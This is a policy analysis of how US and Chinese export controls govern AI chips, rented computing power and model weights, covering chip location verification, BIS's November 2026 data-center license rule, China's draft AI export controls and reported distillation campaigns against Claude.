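IAPS worked through an example with measured internet speeds and a landmark server in Osaka. A message from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which would place a chip there within 933 km of Osaka and rule out China. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds one way, which would place a chip there within 4,848 km. That limit is more than three times the actual distance from Shanghai to Osaka because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues.

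The Shanghai result does not prove that the chip is in China, because a circle of that size around Osaka also contains all of Japan. A slow reply therefore leaves the chip's location uncertain, although a fast one can rule out a prohibited location.

Locating an uncleared chip is harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes estimating a chip's position by combining the delays from several landmark servers, for instance by comparing them with past measurements from each server. But for export controls, it is usually enough to show that a chip is not in China, and a single server near the chip can do that.

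### Slow replies, silent chips and stolen keys

Chips that are where their owners say they are will often respond slowly, and a badly routed connection can make a nearby chip appear to be on another continent. IAPS reports that a message takes an average of about 356 milliseconds to travel from Seoul to Shanghai and back, slightly longer than from Seoul to Bratislava and back, though Bratislava is about nine times as far away.

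If designers assume that a smuggler might use signals faster than fiber, they have to allow for 300 km per millisecond. The test could then place the chip in Tokyo only within 1,400 km of Osaka, a range that includes Shanghai, so the chip would no longer pass. Based on some experiments with real timings, IAPS suspects that this stricter test could, in more than half of cases, fail to clear chips that haven't been smuggled.

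More landmark servers would help, especially near borders. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao, so a chip in Seoul would have to respond to a local server within 6 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. That should be easy if the landmark server is in the same city as the data center, but much harder if the nearest one is in Tokyo.

A smuggler might also attack the system itself. Someone who took over a landmark server could falsify its measurements, which is a reason to keep these servers out of a hostile government's reach. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might also be able to extract its secret key. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen without any delay. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognized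 chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

These attacks take skill, and many smugglers have relied on cruder methods such as new labels and false invoices. IAPS compares location verification to a spam filter, which is worth having even though a determined sender can beat it. The comparison seems right for small traders, but less so for a network moving billions of dollars' worth of servers, which could afford to hire specialists.

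Leaving a chip switched off takes no skill. Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip cannot respond until it has been installed and connected to a network, so the method cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. The servers that Super Micro's customer allegedly sent straight on to China would never have responded from Southeast Asia, but legitimately held servers stored there until a building opened would not have responded during that time either.

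BIS could set a deadline for chips to respond after delivery. If the registry showed that a data center received 5,000 chips in March, and none had responded by September, an inspector could visit the warehouse. The owner might have a good explanation, such as a late power connection, and BIS could extend the deadline once the inspector had seen the chips. Without a registry, BIS would not know which chips should be responding, so it could not tell when they failed to.

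Some data centers keep their machines offline for security, so their owners would need another way to prove where the chips are, such as regular inspections. Location verification also cannot show who is using a chip, so a chip that stays in Malaysia would pass every location check even if a Chinese company were renting it.

### The cost, and the software Nvidia already has

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the necessary chip software would cost under $1 million to write, and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. The second figure is based on 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS's original paper gave a lower estimate, in which a few dozen servers would be enough to track which chips were outside restricted countries, at a total cost of less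 than $1 million over several years.

Because compliant chips may often fail the test, the larger network seems more realistic. It would still be cheap at $12.5 million, about the price of 31 servers with eight H100s each. Following up on failures would probably cost more, and these estimates do not appear to include it. If BIS monitored a million chips and 1% failed for innocent reasons, it would have 10,000 to investigate, though many would be in the same few buildings because a network fault usually affects a whole site.

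Developers have built a rudimentary version of the method for the H100, which shows that an existing chip can sign and return a challenge without new hardware. It is weaker evidence that the method would work against an owner trying to defeat it.

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centers monitor temperature, power use and faults. On each server, the operator installs a small program that sends data to Nvidia but cannot change how the server works. Nvidia has published the code so that customers can see what it collects.

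The software also checks each chip's identity. As Nvidia explained in May 2026, the chip signs measurements of its own state with a built-in certificate, and an Nvidia service confirms that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. These checks run daily or on demand and work on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not on the H100 or H200. Since developers got a prototype working on the H100, the obstacle is probably Nvidia's software rather than the older chips.

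On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies, such as Megaspeed, that specialize in renting out AI chips. The software currently monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), but that is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported.

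Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalty is for ignoring it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A smuggler will not install the program on servers bound for China, so Nvidia would have to compare the chips it sold to a customer with the chips that report in, and ask about any that are missing. It has the sales records to do this for its direct customers, but it would need a resale registry for those who buy from resellers.

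Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be checking on customers who pay it. Avellar and Grunewald expect chip manufacturers to set up the landmark servers too. BIS could reduce the conflict by running some servers itself, or by receiving the raw results directly instead of asking Nvidia for them during an audit.

BIS can act without waiting for Nvidia. Grunewald and Fist suggest that it could require owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of importing the chips. BIS could add that condition to the licenses now required for Malaysia, Thailand and the other three countries. The condition would not cover US-owned companies there, which do not need a license.

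### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a House bill introduced by Republican Bill Huizenga and cosponsored by Democrat Bill Foster, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require location verification on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, so timed replies would be one option. Chip manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the Commerce Department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

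The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate later included it in its version of the annual defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that, as of November 11, the Trump administration had discussed the provisions with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Senator Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to include the measure in the final defense bill, and that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

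Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring" that can prevent diversion. If the Commerce Department accepts inventory monitoring, a company might comply by reporting which chips are in its fleet, without timing any replies. That could be nearly as good as location tracking if someone independent checks the reports, but much worse if the company only fills in a form.

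Critics and supporters disagree about whether the technology is ready. Technology and semiconductor trade associations told Congress that it was untested and needed years of review. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that prototypes already work on the H100 and that Nvidia itself has called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, but James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argues that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS estimates that a rollout could take as little as six months.

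Supporters of location verification have the better case on whether it can be built, especially now that Nvidia requires its own tracking software. The trade associations are right that nobody has tested it at scale against people trying to cheat. The Commerce Department could start with a few high-risk countries and find out how many legitimately used chips fail the check before extending the rule to everyone.

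Nvidia mainly objects to what else a government might build into a chip. Its *No Backdoors, No Kill Switches, No Spyware* cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in the 1990s that let officials listen in. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with it, and Nvidia argues that its existence undermined users' confidence in their systems' security. Nvidia also warns that a kill switch, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely, would create a single point of failure. A hacker who took control of the switch could shut down computers at hospitals or banks as well as those used by smugglers.

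This is a strong argument against kill switches, but location verification does not need one. In the design that IAPS describes, the owner proves roughly where a chip is, and nobody can monitor it without the owner's participation. A hacker who broke into a landmark server could falsify results, which would harm enforcement but would not stop any chips from working. The software on the chip would add some risk, since any new program that handles secret keys could contain flaws. Publishing the code, as Nvidia has done with the program that customers install for Fleet Intelligence, would let outsiders look for flaws.

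The fear that location checks will lead to remote shutdown is more reasonable. IAPS itself discusses "region locking", in which a chip would shut down or slow down if it could not verify its location. The bill's study of further safeguards could also lead to similar proposals. Automatic shutdown would be a terrible idea because, under strict settings, the test might fail half of all legitimate chips. Congress could make the bill easier to accept by stating that a failed check may lead to questions or an inspection, but never to remote disabling.

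American companies could still lose sales if foreign buyers distrust the software, even if it is harmless. A foreign government choosing chips for its tax office may not want them to answer messages from servers under American control, and it may not believe assurances about what the messages contain. Nvidia still says its chips contain no hardware tracking or kill switches, but it can no longer tell every foreign customer that its monitoring software is optional.

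Other buyers may welcome a way to prove they are honest. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the new licensing rules risk "vilifying an entire region" and are slowing customers in Malaysia who have already passed background checks. But he said his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. IAPS similarly suggests that the United States would have less need to restrict whole countries if individual owners could show where their chips are.

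## Controlling computing power rented from data centers abroad

Suppose a data center in Malaysia buys 2,000 H100s and never moves them. The chips would pass every inspection and location check, but a Chinese company that cannot lawfully buy them could still rent them, upload its training data and download the finished model.

### Why renting was largely lawful until November 2026

BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules. Its October 2023 license requirement covered advanced chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, but BIS did not explicitly say whether that phrase included a company that only rented the chips, as the National Law Review points out.

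In May 2025, BIS warned that anyone supplying chips or cloud services to train models for Chinese companies might need a license. According to the risk-research company Kharon, this applied only if the exporter knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider that rented chips to a Chinese company for an ordinary chatbot had little reason to think it was breaking the law. BIS also treats it as a red flag if a cloud provider cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China, but a red flag only obliges the chip seller to inquire.

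BIS bases its claim that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals on a broad reading of the word "for". As Holland & Knight explains, BIS considers an export to be "for" a Chinese company if that company was the direct or indirect purchaser or used more than 50% of the data center's computing power. It advises violators to report themselves.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and BIS's own conduct supports that view. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have expanded the agency's authority to cover cloud access, but the bill has not become law, according to WilmerHale. BIS might have wanted the law just to remove doubt, but a data center that relied on its earlier advice could still fairly argue that nobody had warned it.

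### Chinese companies in Southeast Asian data centers

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models back to China, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used to* (2025). A provider that watched for large uploads from China would have missed this transfer. A reliable control therefore has to identify customers regardless of where their internet traffic comes from.

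Malaysia's trade ministry replied that it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law. It added that AI servers were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions. Malaysia later found no illicit trade, which is unsurprising if the rental was legal.

In another case, Moonshot allegedly used servers in Thailand to train its Kimi K3 model, though Fedasiuk's account relies on the White House. Few such cases are public, but renting may have given China more computing power than smuggling. ChinaTalk's range for rented capacity starts at 600,000 H100-equivalents, above its median estimate of 452,000 for smuggled chips.

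### The license requirement for data centers

The rule that BIS published on November 19, 2026, applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States. Suppliers of advanced chips, or of servers containing them, need a license if they know that a data center provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved) to companies covered by the headquarters rule. These are companies based in Macau or one of the 22 countries in group D:5, and their subsidiaries. No license exceptions are available, and BIS decides on applications case by case.

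The rule also covers indirect access. If a Japanese company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the data center's supplier may need a license.

BIS counts the combined capacity of linked data centers, which are separate sites that work as a single pool over a network, so a provider cannot avoid the requirement by splitting a customer's 1,000 H100s between two connected buildings.

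A seller's obligation depends on what it knows at the time of the sale, but the data center's obligation continues after the chips are installed. BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a transfer within the country, which needs a license even if the chips stay where they are. Suppose a Chinese customer rents 500 H100s, with a combined TPP of 7.9 million. If it asks for 400 more, the total rises to 14.2 million, and the data center needs a license before it can agree. Replacing the original 500 with the same number of B200s would bring the total to 18 million. Sellers that ship without a license must warn recipients about this license requirement, according to the National Law Review (2026).

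Foreign data centers run by American companies have to comply as well, although those companies are exempt from the new license requirement for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries. WilmerHale questions whether current law gives BIS the authority to impose every part of the rule, since the rule effectively regulates a service that foreign companies provide abroad. A data center operator could challenge BIS in court but would probably worry about losing its supply of Nvidia chips in the meantime.

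A seller must get customer-screening records from a data center that cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau. This is partly to prevent a Chinese company from escaping the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. If the data center won't answer, the seller can overcome the presumption of knowledge only by resolving the doubt before shipping.

That presumption puts pressure on a data center only when it wants more hardware. An operator with all the chips it needs can ignore its suppliers' questions, and BIS would then have to investigate the operator directly.

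Data centers that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Whether they meet the deadline depends on how quickly BIS processes applications. The transition applies to data centers providing a "significant volume" of computing power, a term BIS did not define. A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that this includes anything above 12 million TPP.

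BIS exempted computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content in online shops and on social media. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier made.

The exemption lets data centers keep some Chinese customers whose work poses little military risk. But a customer could use the same chips to recommend shoes during the day and train a language model at night, and the provider may not be able to tell without inspecting the customer's software. Katten also points out that the rule appears to contradict itself. In the preamble, BIS gives operators that serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a license, which would make the exemption temporary. Katten recommends confirming that the exemption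 is available before relying on it.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, and 12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is just under 758. A Chinese company can therefore rent 757 H100s from a data center without crossing the threshold. The National Law Review made the same calculation for several chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
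|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Exceeding the threshold would take 95 servers with eight H100s each, which would cost about $38 million at $400,000 per server. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice that much computing power each year without a license.

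The threshold is low compared with what the largest models require. If 757 H100s ran continuously at 40% of their peak speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training computation at which the US government once planned to control model weights. But the same chips could train smaller models, adapt existing ones or run a finished model for many users.

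TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental does not affect its total TPP. A company that rents 5,000 H100s for a week uses 840,000 chip-hours and crosses the threshold. A company that rents 750 for a year uses 6.6 million chip-hours, nearly eight times as many, but stays below it.

The threshold's reach also depends on whether a data center has to add together the computing power it rents to different Chinese customers. Katten describes the threshold as applying to computing power for a single company, and suggests keeping a total for each corporate group. Holland & Knight refers to computing power for companies, in the plural. Two unrelated Chinese start-ups that each rented 400 H100s would be below the threshold on the first reading and above it on the second, so a cautious provider would count their computing power together.

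BIS's interpretation of the 2023 rule creates a second test, based on the customer's share of the data center. The two tests can give different answers, as these examples with H100s show:

| Chips rented by one Chinese company | Chips in the data center | 12 million TPP test | 50% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10,000 | Below | Below (4%) |
| 400 | 500 | Below | Above (80%) |
| 1,100 | 10,000 | Above | Below (11%) |
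| 1,100 | 2,000 | Above | Above (55%) |

So a small data center built mainly for one Chinese customer may require a license even if it is well below 12 million TPP. The new rule added the case in the third row, in which a Chinese company rents a large number of chips from an even larger provider. The 2023 rule does not cover that case, even as BIS now interprets it.

### Splitting a rental among several providers

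Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers. Each rental comes to 11.1 million TPP, so no provider crosses the threshold. Together they supply 3,500 chips with 55.4 million TPP, more than four and a half times the threshold.

Splitting computing power across sites slows the training of a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and this is much slower between distant buildings than within one. But a company can easily divide up other work, such as running separate experiments or answering users' questions. If it used its own software to join the five sites into one pool, BIS might consider them linked data centers, but the providers might never find out that the sites had been joined.

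BIS can also inform a company that it needs a license because its chips present an unacceptable risk of a restricted use. That might help against a split rental that BIS already knows about, but BIS first has to discover it. Several records could help:

| Record | Who has it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rental contracts and invoices | Each provider | The customer's name and how much it rented there |
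| Ownership records | Company registries and providers | Whether differently named customers have the same parent |
| Usage logs | Each provider | How many chips the customer used at the same time |
| Bank transfers | The customer's bank | Payments to all five providers |
| Network records | Providers and telecom companies | Heavy traffic between the sites |

Records of the bank transfers could reveal the whole arrangement at once, but US investigators would struggle to get them from a bank in China. The most practical alternative is for every provider to report its large customers and their ultimate parents to one agency, which could then add up the rentals. The agency would also need the usage logs, because without them a company that moved one job through five providers in turn would look as if it were using all five at once.

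The reporting threshold would have to be much lower than the license threshold. If providers reported every customer above 1.2 million TPP, a company could rent up to 75 H100s from each one without being reported. It would need 11 providers to exceed 12 million TPP unreported, compared with two if the reporting threshold were 12 million. But a lower threshold would also make providers report many more customers, most of them harmless.

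### Identifying customers, auditing capacity and reporting to governments

The November rule relies mainly on providers to identify their customers. Unlike chip sellers, providers can suspend service if a customer comes under new ownership. But they lose revenue when they turn a customer away, and a front company can fool even an honest provider. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that if BIS regulated cloud access, which it now does, providers could also compare a customer's stated use with its line of business. For example, a furniture importer that rents 700 H100s should have to explain why it needs them.

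The rule does not extend these checks to data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company that a Malaysian provider turned away could try to rent chips from a provider in Virginia. In 2024 BIS proposed making US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, according to a comment letter from the Consumer Technology Association (2024), an industry group. BIS intended the proposal to deter hackers, but the checks would also help identify foreign companies renting AI chips.

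A capacity audit can test whether a provider has left a customer off its list by comparing the chips the provider owns with those it has assigned to customers. Suppose a provider owns 10,000 H100s, and its records show 6,000 rented to named customers and 1,500 under repair or idle. The remaining 2,500 have a TPP of 39.6 million, over three times the threshold, so the provider should have to explain who is using them. If it claims that these chips are idle too, the auditor can check the electricity meter, which should show the 1.75 megawatts they would draw at full load.

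Many customers rent chips by the hour, so the auditor would have to count chip-hours as well as chips. The audit is also less useful for larger providers. For a provider with 100,000 H100s, 758 chips are less than 1% of the total, and ordinary errors in the records could hide them. A capacity audit does not reveal whether a named customer is a front for somebody else. Avellar and Grunewald call these audits novel and rate them as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive.

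Regular reports to a government would help it detect rentals split among several providers, which no single provider can see. According to the trade publication Capacity, the validated status that BIS abolished in November required some data centers to submit periodic reports and undergo on-site inspections. BIS now requires suppliers to report computing power for recommender systems, but under the exemption, a data center that rents a Chinese company 700 H100s to train a language model does not have to file a similar report. Malaysia's plan to collect data on chip imports and electricity use would help auditors check a provider's total capacity, but not identify its customers.

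Governments could also ban rentals based on where the customer's parent company is headquartered. BIS's May 2025 policy depended on knowing whether a training run had a military purpose, which providers could rarely tell. The location of a headquarters is usually easier to establish. But a ban would also stop a Chinese hospital from renting computing power to analyze scans, and a company could evade it by moving its headquarters to Singapore while the same people in China continued to run it.

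BIS chose a reasonable compromise that bases the license requirement on where the customer's parent is headquartered, exempts rentals below a threshold, and includes checks for Chinese control. Its weakest point is that no agency adds up rentals across providers. Reports that identify each large customer's parent would do more to fix this than stricter identity checks at each provider, because all five providers in the example could identify their customer correctly and still miss the total.

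### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

Like resellers, data centers may be reluctant to tell suppliers about their customers, because a server builder also sells to competing data centers. An independent auditor could help here too, but BIS would have to accept the auditor's result as sufficient information. Capacity audits pose a limited threat to privacy, because the auditor needs to know who used the chips and for how long but does not need to see the customer's data or model.

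As with chip sales, providers can afford thorough checks only on large customers. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s would cost about $13 million a year, so a $20,000 investigation of the customer would add less than 0.2% to the cost. Providers could use automated checks for small customers, as long as they add up rentals by related companies.

Losing customers could cost providers much more than checking them. After BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, the National Law Review warned that Southeast Asian cloud providers would consider using Huawei chips if that let them keep selling to Chinese companies, the largest customers in the region. The United States would have less influence over a provider that switched, because the provider would no longer need American chips.

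The threat is real but does not necessarily defeat the rule's purpose. A Chinese company that has to rent Huawei chips gains less than before if those chips are slower or in short supply. The rule would backfire if the added business helped Huawei expand production and improve its software enough to win other customers. The rule took effect only a few weeks ago, so nobody can judge this yet. The exemption for recommender systems reduces the risk by leaving some Chinese demand with providers that use Nvidia chips.

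Foreign governments also have reasons to object. Fortune reports that when reporters asked about the engineers in Malaysia in 2025, China's foreign ministry said it opposed "any act of coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China". Malaysia offered to help other governments monitor sensitive trade and has since asked Washington to clarify the November rule. If Malaysia did not require its data centers to reveal their customers, BIS would have to rely mostly on its control over future chip supplies to get that information.

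BIS may still change the rule in response to public comments. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites among the key issues for companies to comment on. A higher threshold would spare more providers from applying for licenses, but it would also let customers rent more chips without a license by splitting their rentals among unconnected providers. Five such providers can supply up to 3,785 H100s without a license at a threshold of 12 million TPP, and could supply 7,575 at 24 million.

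## Controlling who can use a model or obtain its weights

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent enough chips may still be able to use a model that someone else trained. It could open an account with the developer, buy access through a reseller or cloud platform, or obtain a copy of the weights and run the model itself.

### Three ways to get access

Customers of a developer's own service send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software use the model directly. The customer's account serves as the certificate. It is sometimes backed by an identity document, but often only by an email address and a payment card.

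When a customer uses a model through a reseller or cloud platform, that company holds the customer's account and is supposed to check the customer. The developer sees only what that company records and agrees to share.

Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need an account to use it. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can download them without a certificate, whether that is a government license or a private contract. Auditors can inspect how an approved holder stores the files, but they cannot count copies. Unlike a smuggled server, a stolen copy leaves nothing missing, because the original stays where it was.

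| Access | Certificate | What the developer can check afterward | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | An account, sometimes with a verified identity | Requests, volume and payments | The developer suspends the account |
| Reseller or cloud platform | An account with the platform, and the platform's contract | Whatever the platform shares | The platform suspends the customer, or the developer cuts off the platform |
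| Holding the weights | A license or contract, or nothing if the weights are public | How an approved holder stores them | Usually it doesn't |

Even a genuine account may not identify the end user. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the American developer Anthropic reported that some questions sent to Moonshot's Kimi models reached Anthropic's model, Claude. One of them, about closed-circuit television surveillance, was linked to China's People's Liberation Army. If that is right, a military user was getting answers from a service that would not have accepted it as a customer.

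### The US attempt to license weights

According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have imposed the first export controls on model weights. The controls would have covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending such weights to any country would have required a license, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan (Mondaq, 2025). Those companies could have received the weights without a license anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries.

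Some foreign models were covered too. If an Indian company had trained a closed model of that size on US-controlled chips, BIS would have treated the weights and any later modified version as subject to American rules.

Published weights were exempt. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even above the 10^26 threshold. The second exemption was sensible, because there is little point in licensing a model if the buyer can download a better one. But it also let a foreign developer end controls on a closed American model by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

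BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) did not restrict API access. Data centers with special validated status could serve controlled models to customers, and BIS said it would prohibit this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing resources inside the United States.

BIS focused instead on where the weights were stored. Companies using the exception for allies had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used, vet the people with access, and have an accredited outside assessor certify the building's security every year. They also had to limit how much information could leave through any interface to the weights. If an interface was fast enough to extract the weights within six months, access had to go through a narrow API that the company had reviewed and secured.

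A model with 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. An interface that can send out 127 kilobytes per second could in theory leak the whole model in six months (about 15.8 million seconds). A service that answers 1,000 people at once, at 200 bytes per second each, sends out more than that. A speed limit alone therefore cannot protect the weights of a popular model, and the review of the API matters more.

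Nobody had to apply for a license, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before the compliance date, May 15, 2025, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations, though some AI companies had supported it. When BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, there was still no record of how many licenses companies would have needed or whether the controls would have kept weights from anyone.

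The November rule on rented chips restricts some access to models, although BIS wrote it for computing power. Katten explains that it also applies when a data center's customer provides models to a Chinese company. If a Japanese firm used 758 H100s in a Tokyo data center to run a model for a Chinese bank, the data center could need a license, even though the bank only sends questions and receives answers. A data center in Virginia would not need a license to host the same service.

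### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, computing clusters and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. The draft would ban companies from exporting six of the technologies and require a license for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

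ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a large model's weights, source code and training methods would need a license if the model met any of these tests:

- at least 10^26 operations in training, the same threshold that BIS chose
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency

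As of October 20, no published Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold. The largest had used roughly a fifth as much computation. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, exceeded the second threshold of 2 trillion parameters. A developer could stay just below that threshold, though this would get harder to justify commercially as models grow. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The third test would be the hardest to apply, because the draft does not name a ranking organization and such organizations often disagree.

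Export restrictions can also depend on a model's training data. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists models trained on China's "core data" among the prohibited exports. Models trained on less sensitive "important data" would need a license, unless that data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer met several other conditions. An official could not confirm that percentage from the finished weights and would need the developer's training records.

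Whether a company needs a license would also depend on how the model reaches its foreign users. The commerce ministry set out the distinctions in answers that IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprinted:

| How a restricted model reaches a foreign user | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Not controlled |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Not controlled |
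| The provider's own cloud servers abroad | License, which could be automatic |
| Other local deployment abroad | License |
| Open release | License, which could be automatic |
| Technology that is already public | Not controlled |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposal as a way to limit transfers of technology that China considers vital to its security and its competition with Washington. Like the abandoned US rule, the proposal leaves API access open, so a competitor could still learn a lot from a model's answers. The two differ on open weights, for which BIS required no license. The proposal's automatic license would not stop a release, but it would give the ministry a record of who published what.

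The ministry already collects such records. Since October 16, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before transferring them, which includes licensing a model's weights for use abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that six days later, a state media-affiliated account said two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. That speed suggests officials were recording the exports more than examining them. Exporters also decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, so the register will miss companies that mistakenly or dishonestly treat theirs as not covered.

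The export controls were still a draft on December 1, according to Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026). ChinaTalk points out that developers have an incentive to publish their largest models before the rules become final, because technology already public would be exempt.

### What developers require of their users

American developers have set their own conditions for access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic also excluded any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other unsupported regions. It therefore has to trace ownership through chains of companies, much as a chip seller would under the suspended Affiliates Rule, even though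 some of its customers may spend only a few dollars.

OpenAI does not support access from China either. In 2025 it began asking organizations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using some of its advanced models through the API. This makes it more expensive to open many accounts, because each one needs a real or forged document, but it does less to reveal who employs the person named on the document.

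Developers have also limited some models, or some uses of them, to approved users. Anthropic initially released Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organizations that would use it to protect software. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program relaxes some restrictions on security work for users who verify their identity. These programs resemble export licenses, except that a company rather than a government decides who qualifies.

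A developer can investigate 50 organizations far more thoroughly than 50 million accounts. But if each of the 50 gives 200 employees access, 10,000 people can use the model, and the developer has to rely on the organizations to vet them. Approved organizations should therefore have to name their users, or at least keep logs that identify them.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A developer who does it with a competitor's model without permission gets around controls on weights, because the new model reproduces some of the original's abilities without the developer obtaining its weights.

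In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

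That is an average of just under 700 exchanges per account, over campaigns that lasted from weeks to months. An honest programmer could easily use Claude that much. A limit on each account would therefore have done little, and Anthropic had to find the connections between accounts. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

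ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's September findings, which attribute 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. Copying may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

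It is hard to tell how much the copiers gained. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but could not quantify them precisely. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from American developers. Still, the scale of the traffic suggests that whoever sent it thought the answers were worth considerable effort.

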